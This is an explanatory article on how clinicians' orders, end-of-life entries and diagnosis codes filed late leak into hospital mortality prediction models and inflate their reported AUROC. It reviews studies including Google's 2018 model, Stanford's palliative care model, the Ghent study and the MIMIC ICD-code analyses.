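| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

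A test repeated within a day, like a blood count taken in the middle of the night, usually means that a doctor was worried. The order reflects what the doctor found on examining the patient, much of which is recorded nowhere else. The order is therefore information about the patient's health, and a model that ignores it will predict worse.

The predictive value of the hour still depends on what clinicians do. Suppose 100 patients have a normal count at 4 am because a doctor was worried, and 85.4% of them survive. The hospital then moves its routine blood draw to 4 am, which adds 900 patients with normal counts, 95% of whom survive. Survival among everyone tested at that hour rises to 94%. No patient's health has changed, but the hour is now much less useful for predicting death, and a model trained on the old schedule would overestimate the risk for the 900 added patients. Agniel and colleagues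 say that a model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals where they worked.

The effect may be a different size for hospital deaths. The study mixed clinic visitors with inpatients, and early-morning tests come mostly from inpatients, who are sicker. Adjusting for the setting explained some, but not all, of the association with the hour. The models were also deliberately simple, each using one type of test, so the 68% doesn't show how much timing would add to a full record.

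Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who used hospital charges to show how much such traces can predict, describe how a model can go wrong when it relies on the order for a test rather than the result. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still predicts a high risk because it has learned that the order is associated with bad outcomes. A doctor who trusts the score may then order more tests to find out why it is high, and the new orders change the pattern that the model learned.

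### Accuracy before and after staff respond

Scoring a model only on predictions made before the staff respond can show how far it depends on their response. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *EHR2Trace*) cites two such tests of sepsis models from Epic, a vendor of EHR software. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 when the evaluation included every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluation excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. The AUROC of an updated version fell much less, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the evaluation stopped at the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture.

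Neither drop measures exactly what the clinicians contributed, because an earlier cutoff also changes which patients remain and how far ahead the model must predict. The two tests also used different cutoffs. Still, the tests show that the dependence varies between models and that an overall AUROC can't reveal it.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues use "leakage" only for information that would not yet have been available at the time of prediction. They accept an order that is already visible as valid input, but if a model's accuracy depends on such orders, it isn't evidence that the model works before clinicians have recognized the problem. In practice, this is close to the use-based view, and the two differ mostly in what they call leakage.

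### One consultation, three uses

A doctor may request a palliative care consultation on day two of a patient's stay, and a model may then predict death in the hospital from the record at the end of that day. The request passes the time rule because it precedes the prediction, but whether it belongs in the model depends on what the prediction is for.

The first use is adjusting hospital death rates for case mix, that is, for how ill each hospital's patients are. An analyst compares the deaths at a hospital with the number a model expects for such patients. The time rule hardly matters here because the stays are over and the analyst isn't trying to forecast deaths. The consultation often marks someone who arrived with an incurable illness, and a hospital should not look dangerous because it admits dying patients. The consultation is therefore a fair predictor for this use, provided that hospitals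 request consultations for similar patients.

Adjusting hospital death rates for palliative care consultations goes wrong if some hospitals request them more readily than others. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally ill patients and each has 50 deaths. The first requests 60 consultations and the second 20. The model assigns a risk of 35% to patients with a consultation and 3% to the rest, so the expected number of deaths is 60 × 0.35 + 940 × 0.03 = 49 at the first hospital and 20 × 0.35 + 980 × 0.03 = 36 at the second. The second appears to have 37% more deaths than expected, only because its doctors call the palliative team less often. An error on day one may also be what made a patient ill enough to need a consultation, and the consultation would then raise the patient's predicted risk and help to hide the error. Diagnoses already known on arrival are safer to adjust for.

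The same entry is a leak when the model is used for the second purpose, to warn of unexpected deterioration. Suppose that 20% of the patients who die and 1% of survivors have a palliative care consultation by the end of day two. In a hospital with 10,000 stays and 200 deaths, that is 40 patients who die and 98 who survive. If the model ranks these 138 patients first and the other features have an AUROC of 0.85, the reported AUROC rises to 0.87 by the formula from the previous section. But if a rescue team can review 200 patients, 138 of those reviews go to people whose doctors have already asked for palliative care, which leaves 62 for finding the other 160 patients who die.

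Removing the palliative consultation as a feature does not require excluding the patients who had one. Some of them see the palliative team for pain and still want every treatment, and they can deteriorate unexpectedly. An order that limits treatment is a better reason to exclude a patient from the test, as the Ghent researchers did with DNR patients. The choice of outcome also matters, because many alarms count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. A patient who has chosen comfort care is unlikely to be transferred, so the consultation might lower the score in a model trained on transfers and raise it in one trained on deaths.

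The third use is prompting a conversation about end-of-life care. Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and palliative care often starts late, so a prompt could help. It doesn't help the patient in the example, because her doctor has already arranged the conversation. For this use, it works best to have the system take her off the list because of the consultation, and to measure accuracy on the patients who remain. But a consultation from a stay two years ago can fairly raise the score, because it may point to a serious illness in someone whose wishes nobody has asked about since.

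Another solution is to count contact with palliative care as part of the outcome. The model then predicts which patients will die or need such care, and detecting a referral already in the record doesn't raise its measured accuracy. But the model learns from past referrals, so it may also miss the kinds of patients whom doctors tended to overlook.

### The case for keeping such features

A good argument for keeping the consultation in all three models is that a risk estimate should be as accurate as the record allows. If patients with a consultation have a 35% risk of death, a model that omits the consultation and predicts 4% because the blood pressure is normal is misleading about that patient. The day team may also have requested the consultation, while the doctor on call at night has never met the patient and can learn the day team's judgment from the score. Deleting the entry may not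 remove the model's dependence on the consultation, because the consultation leaves other traces in the record, and the remaining dependence is harder to see.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues criticize the use of such models to guide individual decisions, but they accept much of this. They see value in models that learn clinicians' prognoses from their actions, for example to plan staffing, estimate the outlook for groups of patients or give patients a number for their own prognosis. They also suggest comparing such a model with one trained directly on scans or other measurements. If the two disagree, either the measurement model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and both possibilities are worth checking.

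This justifies keeping the feature when the aim is the best estimate of risk, but it does not justify presenting the resulting AUROC as evidence of early warning. A developer who wants both can keep the consultation in the model and separately report accuracy for predictions made before any consultation, DNR order or similar sign. Even that accuracy may overstate the model's performance, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues point out, because clinicians become suspicious before the first sign is recorded. A nurse worried about a patient may check blood pressure hourly long before anyone writes an order, and those extra readings are already in the record.

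## What have re-examinations of the best-known mortality models found?

Google's 2018 study is the best-known attempt to predict hospital deaths from entire health records. Its data are not public, for privacy reasons, and its models depend on Google's internal computing systems. No outside team appears to have rerun the models, with or without end-of-life orders as inputs. Critics have had to rely on the published text and on data from other hospitals, so most of what follows about this study is inference.

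### What the Google study reported

Rajkomar and colleagues used records from the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Chicago to train separate models for each hospital. For each hospital, they combined the predictions of three neural networks. The first was a recurrent network, which processes a record in order. The second used attention, which learns how much weight to give each entry. The third was built from many simple yes-or-no rules about entries and their times.

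For comparison, the researchers built a conventional score, a logistic regression on four vital signs and 24 common laboratory tests. These are the AUROCs for death in the hospital:

| Prediction time | San Francisco | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours before admission | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| At admission | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 24 hours after admission | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Conventional score, 24 hours after admission | 0.85 | 0.86 |

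The conventional score is a simpler method than the networks and uses far less of the record, so we can't tell from its lower AUROC which difference matters more. A presentation on the study by Tangchitnob (2023) describes two further logistic regressions that used all the available variables, which makes them the fairer comparison for judging the networks.

The rows for earlier prediction times limit how much leakage there can be. The AUROC is 0.87 a day before admission, when ward staff have not yet written any orders for this stay. A comfort care order from the stay therefore can't explain that figure, though a DNR order or hospice referral from an earlier visit could. At admission the AUROC is already 0.90, although the emergency department may have written orders by then. Entries from the first day in the hospital can therefore raise the AUROC by at most 0.05 in San Francisco and 0.03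 in Chicago.

Could DNR orders produce a rise of that size? At the Miami Beach hospital, 35% of the patients who died and 1.4% of the survivors had DNR status on arrival. If a flag that common became available during the first day, the formula for a single flag gives

$$0.35 \times 0.986 + 0.90\,(0.35 \times 0.014 + 0.65 \times 0.986) = 0.93$$

That equals the whole rise in Chicago. To reach San Francisco's 0.95, the flag would have to mark about 56% of the patients who die, a high share for the first day. The calculation shows only that DNR orders could have had an effect of this size. Part of the rise certainly has another source, because the conventional score, which contains no orders, also improved over the first 24 hours.

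### Safeguards and open questions

Rajkomar and colleagues took more care over timing than many later researchers did. Each prediction used only data recorded up to the time it was made. To predict readmission, they left out the current stay's billing diagnoses and procedures, because hospitals typically generate them after discharge. By contrast, 37 of 92 MIMIC studies in a review cited by *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) used such codes to predict outcomes of the same stay. Rajkomar and colleagues also divided the data by patient and left the test set untouched until the final evaluation. They kept patients who later left against medical advice, because a live system could not identify them in advance.

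The main text leaves many technical details to a supplement. It states that each prediction used only information available at the time, but does not specify whether "available" refers to when an event occurred or when its record became available. It mentions no gap between the prediction and the first death that counts, so a death at hour 25 would count as much as one three weeks later. Doctors' orders were among the inputs at both hospitals, but the main text gives no AUROC for patients without a DNR or comfort care order, or for a model trained without those orders.

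Two choices about patients and outcomes also affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. The study included only stays of at least 24 hours so that every prediction time had the same patients, but nobody knows at admission which stays will last that long. It also defined the outcome as death before discharge, so patients who leave for hospice count as survivors even if they die within days. This lowers the measured performance of a model that relies on comfort care orders, because some of the patients it ranks as most likely to die will be counted as survivors.

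Rajkomar and colleagues show what influenced the prediction for one patient, a woman with metastatic breast cancer. A day after admission, the model estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from the conventional score. She died ten days after admission. The highlighted entries in her record included notes about fluid around her lungs, the antibiotics she received, a nurse's rating of her risk of pressure ulcers, and the trade name of a small chest tube. None of these is an end-of-life order, but nearly all are things clinicians wrote or decided, whereas the conventional score used her pulse and three blood values.

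This is weak evidence about the model as a whole, because she is one patient and the test data contain 435 deaths. For the illustration, the researchers also used networks trained on one type of data at a time, not the combination that produced the reported AUROCs.

In *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, two of the researchers, Rajkomar and Oren (2018), acknowledged that the model can draw on a doctor's judgment. If a patient has a fever and a cough and the doctor has prescribed two particular antibiotics, the model can infer that the doctor is treating pneumonia. They described the model as "more like a good listener than a master diagnostician." Their example was about identifying diagnoses, but the model's predictions of death used the same kinds of records.

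### Pinker's letter on rare deaths

News reports soon presented the AUROC as accuracy, as in Fierce Biotech's headline *Google AI predicts hospital inpatient death risks with 95% accuracy*. Pinker (2018) warned in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, a letter to the journal that had published the study, that the public would take an AUROC of 0.95 to mean that a flagged patient has a 95% chance of dying.

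His simulation shows the same effect as the earlier six-patient example. When he lowered the death rate from 50% to 2.5%, the AUROC stayed at about 0.76, while the AUPRC fell from 0.75 to 0.12.

Pinker objected that the Google study did not report precision. One can work it out from the number of patients examined for each death found, 7.4 in San Francisco and 8.0 in Chicago. At the threshold that catches 80% of deaths, precision was about 14% and 13%, compared with about 7% for the conventional score. That is far from 95% but several times the average risk. (Pinker also took the study's 2.3% death rate to mean deaths within 24 hours. It covers deaths at any time during the stay.)

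Pinker's remedy was to report the AUPRC, which is no better than the AUROC at detecting leakage. He came closer to the problem when he asked how many of the high-risk patients the clinicians would have missed. The Google study doesn't address this, and Pinker noted that neither metric can show it.

### What hospital charges can tell us about the Google model

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict death from records of what clinicians do. Their study covered 42.9 million stays at 973 hospitals, and a model using first-day charges and a few details about the patient and hospital achieved an AUROC of 0.89.

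The paper's example of how much a bill can reveal is the first day of a patient with a heart attack. The bill lists two tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, along with a blood thinner, aspirin and a room with heart monitoring. It contains no test results, yet a doctor could guess the diagnosis at once. The network learned from 36,089 different charges of this kind. It also came fairly close to Google's best results on other outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.71 against Google's 0.77 for readmission and 0.82 against 0.86 for a long stay.

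Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models about as accurate as the charges model may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". They argue that a model should have to outperform the charges model before it guides decisions about individual patients.

The result makes that suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the Google model had a leak. The charges model, at 0.89, puts 11 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, more than twice as many as the San Francisco model, which gets 5 wrong at 0.95. The gap with the Chicago model is smaller, since that model gets 7 wrong. The two studies also differ in their hospitals and in how much of the first day their data cover.

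It is also unclear how much of the 0.89 comes from clinicians' decisions. The charges model included the patient's age, type of insurance and type of admission, and the specialty of the admitting doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that such details, without any charges, captured most of the signal. The charges also include routine orders, which the researchers could not separate from orders that reflect a doctor's concern.

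A bigger difficulty is that the same argument also supports the opposite conclusion. Google's conventional score used only vital signs and laboratory results and reached 0.85 and 0.86, so one could just as well conclude that the full model gets its accuracy from measurements of the patient's body. The two kinds of data overlap because clinicians respond to what they measure. When a patient's blood pressure drops, a doctor orders a drug to raise it, and either entry is a sign that the patient is seriously ill. We therefore can't tell which kind of data the full model relies on just because each predicts well alone.

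Training the same model on the same patients with and without clinicians' orders and notes would show how much those records add to its accuracy. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they measured overall accuracy, not what each type of data adds. Only the Chicago hospital's data included doctors' notes, but they warn against drawing conclusions from a comparison of their two hospitals because the patients differed.

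For the same reason, a model that beats the charges model may still be relying on clinicians' judgment. Notes and precisely timed orders contain far more of that judgment than a list of charges does, so a model could score above 0.89 by using it better, without learning anything more from the patient's measurements.

Another experiment in the charges study supports Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' interpretation. A network trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than a network trained on all patients, even though the second had far more data. The researchers think this is because the same order means different things in different illnesses, so a model does better once a doctor's diagnosis has defined the group. That is plausible, but they deliberately kept their networks basic, and a larger general model might have learned the distinction.

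### A model for finding palliative care patients

Stanford's palliative care model avoids the most obvious end-of-life entries by design. In *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (2018), Avati, Jung and colleagues wanted to find patients who would benefit from palliative care but whose doctors had not referred them. Need for palliative care is hard to define, so they trained a network to predict death within the next 3 to 12 months. Its input was mainly counts of diagnosis, procedure, prescription and visit codes from the previous year, with 13,654 features in all.

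The researchers chose a prediction date for every past patient. For patients who had died, it was the earliest recorded visit between 12 and 3 months before death. For survivors, it was the latest visit with at least 12 more months of records after it. Every patient needed a year of earlier history, and hospital stays took priority over other visits. If the chosen visit was a hospital stay, the prediction date was its second day.

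For example, a man who died on December 1, 2012 might have had clinic visits in January, May and October of that year. The October visit is too close to his death to use, and his prediction date is in January rather than May. If the May visit had been a hospital stay, his prediction date would be the second day of that stay.

The three-month minimum gap before death excludes the last weeks of life, when most DNR orders, comfort care orders and decisions to withdraw treatment enter the record. It would also exclude many palliative consultations. However, the procedure picks dates by counting back from death, which is impossible for a patient who is still alive.

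The AUROC was 0.93 for all patients in the test, but 0.87 for those who were in the hospital on their prediction date. Avati and colleagues designed the system to screen hospital patients every night, so 0.87 is the more relevant figure. At 0.87, 13% of pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 7% at 0.93. Only about 5% of the patients in the study were in the hospital on their prediction date. The rest had their prediction date at some other kind of visit, and many of them were probably healthy enough to be easy to rank.

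A palliative care team then read the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients with very high scores and judged all 50 suitable for referral, including those who lived for more than a year. This gives some support to the choice of outcome. But the paper does not report how many of the 50 already had a referral or a doctor who was planning one, so Pinker's question remains open here too.

Avati and colleagues also explain individual predictions by deleting every occurrence of a code from a patient's record and measuring how far the logarithm of the predicted probability of death falls. The first of their two examples is an 81-year-old man who died and whose predicted probability was 0.946. The most influential code was a history of bladder cancer, and deleting it lowered the logarithm by only 0.0051, which reduced the probability to about 0.941. No single code mattered much, presumably because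 other codes carried the same information.

The second patient survived despite a predicted probability of 0.909. The largest influence on this prediction was the number of visits for scans, 19 in a year. Deleting that count lowers the probability to about 0.73, while deleting the code for cancer that had spread to the liver lowers it to about 0.80. Doctors order scans, often because they are worried, so the prediction for this patient depended heavily on clinicians' behavior months before any end-of-life order. Two patients are too few to show how common this is.

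### Harrell's critique

The statistician Frank Harrell criticized the Stanford model in *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, a post on his website. He thought the study lacked a clear "time zero", the point from which every patient's follow-up should begin, and that this made it easy to introduce bias. For instance, the study excluded patients who died soon after first coming to the hospital, because it required a year of earlier history for every patient.

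The study's rules excluded most patients. Of the 131,009 with a recorded death, only 15,713 (12%) had a suitable prediction date, as did 11% of the other patients. The AUROC of 0.93 therefore describes about one in nine of the patients in Stanford's records. The exclusions don't make it wrong for those patients, but a hospital can't assume it holds for the rest.

Harrell also disputed Avati and colleagues' claim that the model was reasonably calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks roughly matched actual death rates. He pointed out that fewer than 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% died. This gap matters to a doctor who has to act on the predicted risk, but it doesn't affect the AUROC.

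Harrell contrasts the Stanford network with the Intermountain Risk Score, which uses age, sex and common blood tests and reached an AUROC of 0.87 for death within 30 days. Anyone can read the score's list of inputs and confirm that it contains no treatments with "a kind of circularity with death". Nobody can confirm this for the Stanford network, because it uses thousands of codes and outsiders can't use it. Harrell does not show that the network has this problem, and the three-month gap makes the crudest forms of leakage unlikely. The two AUROCs are not directly comparable, because the patients and the time to death differ.

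Accounts of how the hospital used the model also conflict. Avati and colleagues describe a pilot in which the model screened newly admitted patients every day. Harrell says in an undated post that Stanford was not using it in production and had a better calibrated algorithm in its place. Both accounts could be true at different times.

### Audits of models since 2024

Predicting death and survival is still the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. The newest models learn from whole records and generate possible futures for a patient. Nobody appears to have published an outside audit of the largest ones for outcome leakage, so the evidence for their accuracy comes from their developers' own tests.

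One of these models is ETHOS, from *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025). It reached an AUROC of 0.937 for critical outcomes within 12 hours of triage, the first assessment in an emergency department. Few orders for the current visit exist at triage, so there is less opportunity for leakage than in a prediction made late in a stay. Records from earlier visits may still show that a patient was expected to die.

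A newer model, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), has been tested only on historical records, and its developers call for studies on new patients before anyone treats its estimates as individual risks. They also warn that hospital records miss some deaths. A patient who goes home with hospice care and dies there may be recorded as a survivor, which would lower the measured accuracy of a model that correctly ranked the patient as high-risk. Missing deaths can also inflate a model's measured accuracy if it learns to recognize the patients whose deaths the hospital is likely to record.

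*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) examines a different risk, that a model has memorized the records of patients in its training data. Its models predicted death in the hospital from the record up to admission, with AUROCs of about 0.85. This kind of audit can't rule out leakage through orders, because a model that has memorized no patient's record can still learn that comfort care orders precede death, and that rule will work just as well on new patients.

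Sainsbury and colleagues checked their own models for leakage through end-of-life entries by comparing 48-hour records with whole stays, as described earlier. The 48-hour window excludes comfort care orders from later in the stay, but an order from hour 30 is still in the input, and the patient may die at hour 50. Leakage could therefore still affect the 48-hour results that the researchers regard as safe, including an AUROC of 0.880 on the eICU data for the network's full internal activity.

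The clearest finding about a named model comes from its own developers, who found a leak in the previous version. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The model represents a stay as a network of linked points, one of which stands for the whole visit. In the previous version, that point held the patient's age, sex and total length of stay in intensive care. Total length of stay is unknown until the patient leaves the unit, and longer stays were associated with death in these data.

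The developers removed length of stay from the input and stopped using it as an additional training target. They said the new results replace those in their earlier preprint. Because they changed more than one thing, the difference between the old and new AUROCs would not show how much the leaked value had contributed.

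## What happens when records filed late are treated as known early?

The woman with pneumonia died at hour 130, and the ICD codes for her stay were filed at about hour 300. A researcher who joins a table of diagnoses to a table of admissions gets those codes with no indication that they were filed after her death. A model that predicts at hour 6 then has inputs that include codes for problems that arose over the next five days.

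### How a stay becomes a list of codes

Her doctors mostly write notes, and a trained coder translates them into ICD codes for billing. According to the documentation of MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table, coders determine the diagnoses by reading the signed notes, and the hospital bills for them on discharge. The page for the older version, *diagnoses icd*, also places the codes at the end of the stay. Deschepper, Waegeman and colleagues (2020), in *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission*, similarly report that coders at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium search the whole record and use the discharge letter as one of their main sources. For the woman with pneumonia, that letter would cover the infection, the transfer to intensive care, the DNR order, the comfort care and the death.

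Hospitals sometimes code a diagnosis during the stay, but Albu and colleagues describe this as rare. They add that a code seldom reflects when doctors made the diagnosis, and that some codes stand for a condition the doctors considered before settling on another. The order of the codes can also follow billing rules. In MIMIC, sepsis must be the second billed condition, after the microbe that caused it.

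The same code can also cover events from different days. The current US rules, CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), allow a coder to use the DNR code if the patient had that status at any time during the stay. An order the woman brought from a nursing home would leave the same code as one her doctor signed at hour 100. The palliative care code can likewise refer to care that began late. RACmonitor's *Z Codes*, a trade article on these codes, advises coders to make sure that the palliative care started during the stay they are coding.

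### Why a "present on admission" flag does not fix it

US hospitals mark most diagnoses on an inpatient bill with a letter. Y means the condition was present when the doctor wrote the order to admit the patient, and N means it was not. Two other letters cover cases where the record is unclear or the doctor can't tell. The letters don't show when a condition was diagnosed, but a researcher might still use them in place of the missing timestamp, keeping the codes marked Y, dropping those marked N, and describing what is left as the information available at admission.

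The filter removes some leaks. If a patient's heart stops on day four, the coder marks the cardiac arrest N and the model never receives it. But the flag records when the condition began, whereas the time rule depends on when staff could first read about it.

CMS and NCHS set no deadline by which a doctor must have identified a condition for it to count as present on admission, and they accept that a firm diagnosis may take several days. In one of their examples, a patient arrives with pneumonia, and a few days later the doctor documents the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as the cause. The coder marks the code Y because the infection was there on arrival. Suppose the same happened to the woman in our example, and the laboratory identified the bacterium at hour 90. A model that predicts at hour 6 from codes marked Y would be given the bacterium's name 84 hours before her doctors had it.

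Chronic diseases follow the same rule. If a scan on day three reveals a cancer that nobody had suspected, the coder marks it Y because the patient already had it on arrival. The flag is also based on the time of the admission order, not the patient's arrival. A patient may spend ten hours in the emergency department before that order, and anything that develops during that time counts as "present on admission". A model that predicts death at arrival may therefore use a condition that had not yet developed, even if staff recognized it as soon as it appeared.

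The coder assigns the flag only after assigning the codes. Some codes have no flag because they describe circumstances or conditions that are always present on admission. The Ghent researchers treated these codes as known at admission, which is reasonable for their examples, a penicillin allergy and an old heart attack. A researcher who does the same elsewhere has to check that no code on the exempt list describes something that can start during a stay.

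Some diagnoses are safe to use because staff know them early. They learn of a broken leg within minutes and can read about diabetes in the record of an earlier visit. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues accept both points in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025). In MIMIC, however, a coder adds the code for the broken leg after discharge, without a timestamp. Codes from earlier stays are a better source, provided nobody edited them later in a dispute with an insurer.

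### A model with nothing but codes

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well ICD codes alone could predict death. They used 422,534 hospital admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. They gave their models no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, only the ICD codes of the admission whose outcome the models had to predict. The test set was the latest fifth of the admissions, excluding any patient who also appeared in the training data, so shared patients could not cause leakage.

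Three standard methods gave nearly the same AUROC: 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest (the last two combine many decision trees). Given pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the logistic regression model gave the survivor the higher risk in fewer than 3 of every 100. Google's full-record model did so in 5 of every 100 at the hospital where it performed better.

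The odds ratios in the logistic regression show which codes make the model accurate. A code's odds ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of death when the patient's other codes stay the same. Cardiac arrest has an odds ratio of 220, brain death 113 and an encounter for palliative care 98. If a patient's other codes imply a 1% risk of death, adding the palliative care code would raise that risk to about 50%. The brain death estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 13 to 948), but the reason that code predicts death is obvious. In the tree-based models, the codes for DNR status and palliative care were the top two predictors in the random forest, and DNR status was the top predictor in XGBoost.

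Some of the other codes have surprisingly high odds ratios. Acute maxillary sinusitis, an infection of the sinuses in the cheeks, has an odds ratio of 37, higher than the 31 for a ruptured abdominal aneurysm. Ramadan and colleagues attribute such results to rare codes that happened to be more common among the patients who died in this dataset.

A scratch on the surface of the eye was the 17th most important code for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that it is a sign of safety, because a patient whose doctor has time to document a minor eye injury probably has no bigger problem. This is plausible, but their measure of importance shows only how much a code helps the model, not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. If they are right, the late codes help the model identify survivors as well as deaths, and deleting the obvious end-of-life codes would not remove that part of the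 leak.

Ramadan and colleagues write that their results beat published models "trained on the same data" with many more kinds of input. They cite two models. One is Google's, which used records from San Francisco and Chicago, not MIMIC, and the other comes from an earlier paper on ETHOS. Because the comparison with Google's model involves different patients at different hospitals, it can't show that ICD codes beat a full record. The results do show that a model can easily reach a very high AUROC with information that arrives too late.

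The study includes no model limited to diagnoses that staff knew early, so we can't tell how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage. The code for relapsed leukemia (odds ratio 22) also contributes to that figure, and a patient with that disease is at high risk from the first hour.

### How many studies do this?

The same team searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They sorted the results by citations per year and read down the list until they had 50 studies for each version. Of those 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs.

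The count covers well-cited MIMIC studies and many outcomes besides death, including kidney injury and length of stay. All 37 studies count equally, although one that used the codes only to record diabetes and high blood pressure has a much smaller problem than one that used every code. The count therefore shows how common the practice is, but not how much it raised the published results.

Ramadan and colleagues say the MIMIC documentation explicitly warns against this use. The pages for the two diagnosis tables only state when and how the codes arise, but that is enough for a reader to conclude that a model can't have them on day one. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data are at least as badly affected, since outsiders can't look up how those codes were produced, but they acknowledge having no evidence for this.

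Two models from 2026 avoid the error with little work. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* leaves out MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes because nobody can verify that they were available 48 hours into the stay. *TWICE*, a model that generates possible futures for patients in intensive care, keeps the codes but places them at the time of discharge, so that no prediction made during the stay can use them.

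### The Ghent study

The Ghent researchers compared late codes with earlier ones at the same hospital, which the MIMIC study did not do. They used 34,671 patients discharged in 2017, of whom 919 died in the hospital, and trained random forests on ICD codes alone, without age or sex. The first model used every code from the finished stay. The second used only codes flagged as present on admission and those that are always present. For the third, they removed every patient who had a DNR or palliative care code at admission.

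For comparison, they did the same with two older scores. Risk of Mortality is a commercial score that sorts patients into four levels by their diagnoses, and the Charlson index is a weighted count of 17 mostly chronic conditions.

| Data | AUROC, all codes | AUPRC, all codes | AUROC, Risk of Mortality | AUROC, Charlson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes known at discharge | 0.977 | 0.554 | 0.927 | 0.747 |
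| Codes flagged as present on admission | 0.948 | 0.404 | 0.880 | 0.744 |
| The same, without DNR and palliative patients | 0.879 | 0.248 | 0.860 | 0.702 |

The AUROC of 0.977 is almost identical to the best MIMIC result, though the two datasets come from different countries and use different billing codes. Limiting the model to conditions present on admission raises the number of misordered pairs from about 2 in 100 to 5, and removing the DNR and palliative patients raises it to 12.

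The first drop comes from conditions that arose during the stay. The share of diagnoses present on admission was 93% among survivors and 80% among patients who died, so one in five diagnoses in the latter group was a complication or another later development. The Charlson index hardly changes between admission and discharge, as expected of a score that counts long-standing diseases. The Risk of Mortality score changes a good deal, with 16% of the patients who died at its highest level on admission and 33% by discharge.

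The second drop is larger and needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers removed patients and not just two features. If they had deleted only the DNR and palliative codes, the model would still have had to rank, for example, a man with widespread cancer whose doctors had called the palliative team. His other codes would probably have put him near the top, so removing him takes a death that was easy to predict out of the test. Deschepper and colleagues removed these patients on purpose because they wanted a warning system and saw no use in warning staff about a patient already in palliative care. Unlike 0.948, then, 0.879 measures how well the codes can rank the patients whose death staff had not yet prepared for.

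This step removed 3% of the patients but between 39% and 56% of all the deaths. The paper doesn't give the number of deaths removed, but the range can be worked out from its counts. A DNR code was present on admission for 231 patients who died and 469 who survived, and a palliative care code for 286 who died and 234 who survived. That makes 1,220 codes in 1,063 patients, so 157 patients had both. The step removed 360 deaths if all 157 died, and 517 if none of them did.

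If a DNR or palliative code is the flag and the remaining codes have an AUROC of 0.879, these limits and the earlier single-flag formula give an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.94 for all patients together. The actual AUROC was 0.948, so those two codes could account for at least half of the difference between 0.879 and 0.948, and possibly nearly all of it.

The fall in AUPRC from 0.404 to 0.248 looks worse than it is. Deaths made up 2.7% of the original data but only 1.2% to 1.7% of what remained, and random guessing has an AUPRC equal to that share. The original AUPRC was 15 times the random level, and the later one was between 15 and 21 times. By that comparison, the model did not get worse at placing deaths near the top of its ranking, although fewer deaths remained.

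None of the three models could have run at the bedside in 2017. Ghent's coders worked from the discharge letter, so even the codes flagged as present on admission were not available at admission. Deschepper and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if such data become available in real time. The test set was also small, with about 184 deaths before the exclusion and 80 to 112 after it. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the third decimal place means little.

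### Training on backdated codes, testing on what was available

Neither study measures what happens to a model trained on late codes when it has to work without them. Yang and colleagues tested this with *EHR2Trace*, the conversion system whose time rule the first section described. They took 131,007 patients from MIMIC-IV, 3.2% of whom died, and prepared the same records in three ways:

- **Available records only.** An entry counts only if it passes that time rule, so staff could already read it.
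- **Event time only.** An entry counts if the event had happened, even if nobody could read the result yet.
- **Backdated diagnoses.** All diagnoses from the stay move to the time of admission.

The patients, outcomes, split between training and test data, and type of model stayed the same, so any difference comes from the timing. Backdating happens in practice when someone converts a table of diagnoses that has an admission number but no dates, and fills in the admission date.

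With predictions made six hours after admission, the model trained and tested on records available at that time had an AUROC of 0.829, and the model trained and tested on backdated diagnoses had 0.965. Most published comparisons would report only this apparent gain of 0.136. When Yang and colleagues tested the second model on records containing only what was available at hour 6, as in a live hospital, its AUROC fell to 0.642.

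| Hours after admission | Trained and tested on available records | Trained and tested on backdated diagnoses | Trained on backdated diagnoses, tested on available records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

The three columns contain two separate kinds of damage. Yang and colleagues call the first one evaluation inflation: the difference between the AUROC that a leaky test reports for a model and the AUROC of the same model on records available at the time. The second is the training deficit, which is how much worse that model does than one trained properly, when both face the same realistic test. At six hours,

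$$\text{evaluation inflation} = 0.965 - 0.642 = 0.323$$

$$\text{training deficit} = 0.829 - 0.642 = 0.187$$

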